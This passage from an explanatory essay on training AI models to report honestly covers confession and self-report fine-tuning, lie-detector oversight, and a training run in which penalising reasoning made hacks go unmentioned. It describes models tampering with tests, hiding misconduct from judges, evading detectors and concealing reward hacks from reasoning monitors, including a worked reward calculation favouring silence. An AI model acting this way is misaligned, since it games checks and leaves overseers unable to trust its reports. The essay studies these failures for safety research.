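*Self-report fine-tuning*, a related method, trains a model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then truthfully tells the user whether it lied. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that 770 examples were enough to make models admit, under questioning, to hidden goals unrelated to the factual questions. The detection rate was close to perfect, while models without the training revealed almost nothing under the same questioning.

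However, the false answers seem to be necessary for the training to work. The paper's author told Marks in correspondence that training on the honest follow-ups alone had almost no effect, because the model was already honest in all of them. But a model that practises giving false answers may keep giving them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li note in their 2026 project, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, that self-report fine-tuning makes models commit more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training. A developer who measured only the honesty of the reports would see a great improvement and miss the damage to the answers.

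*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by separating the honest reporter from the model that answers. The reporter is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer and on when it writes the report, so training on reports can't make the answers better or worse. Confession training uses the same weights for both outputs, so it could in principle do either.

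### When the report is a false "all is well"

Confessions are useful because a judge can verify an admission by checking the part of the answer the model points to. But to catch a false report that everything is fine, the judge has to search the whole answer for problems, which is as hard as checking it without a confession. Critics of OpenAI's method raised this objection soon after its publication, and some numbers from that discussion illustrate how the problem could defeat the incentive to be honest.

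Suppose a model has tampered with a test in a subtle way. If it says nothing about the tampering and confesses only to some minor faults, there is a 0.1% chance that the judge notices. If it describes the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands the description and marks it as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for an accepted report and 0 for a rejected one, the expected rewards are:

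- silence about the tampering: 1 − 0.001 = 0.999
- full admission: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

In this example, the model earns more reward by staying silent than by admitting misbehavior. One proposed remedy is a bonus for the most serious accurate admission. A bonus of about 0.05 would be enough to make admission earn more here, because 0.95 × 1.052 is just over 0.999. If the judge recognized only one such admission in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A bonus that large is safe only if it never affects the training of the answer, since the model could otherwise earn more by misbehaving and then admitting it.

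The objection applies more generally, because a model can learn to report either the truth or whatever the judge will accept. Both earn the same reward when the judge is right, but only the second is rewarded when the judge is wrong. More training with the same judge therefore wouldn't favour the truth. OpenAI's side replied that a model can't predict the judge perfectly, so it is safer for the model to admit a fault it can prove. They said they were also exploring judges with more computing time than the model, and planned heavy penalties for failing to report any tampering. This reply is reasonable when the cheating is blatant or the model is bad at predicting what the judge will notice. It is less convincing for tasks that are hard to judge, such as a literature review, where even an expert might not see that the model had held back its best work.

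Experiments with lie detectors suggest that the outcome can depend on the quality of the judge. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, added a detector to the step that labels responses as good or bad for training. The model may become more honest or just learn to evade the detector. Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used the detector only to choose which responses to send to trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But if the training data differed from the data used to build the detector, it could wrongly flag a great many honest responses.

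Even a good lie detector would miss omissions. Anthropic notes in its work on these detectors that they score only assertions, while a model can hide a lot without asserting anything false. A confession form is better at exposing omissions because the model has to list every instruction, and a judge can notice a missing one.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Marks's optimism about separate channels rests largely on this example, since models often write phrases like "let's hack" in their reasoning before they exploit a test. Training has put little pressure on models to hide such plans, because graders usually score only the answer.

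Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which that condition failed. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

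| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, silent hacks rose about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1) and openly discussed ones fell by about 10% (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.90). The penalty therefore seems to have removed few of the hacks that the model discussed, and the total still rose.

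In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from comparing two runs, not from a planned experiment. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

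The same caution applies to confessions, status fields and any other record that a model writes about itself and a developer relies on to learn about problems. A safer way to use an admission is to fix the task that rewarded cheating. If a model confesses that it labelled its sentences with false word counts, the developer can replace the judge with a program that counts words, without changing the reward for confessing.
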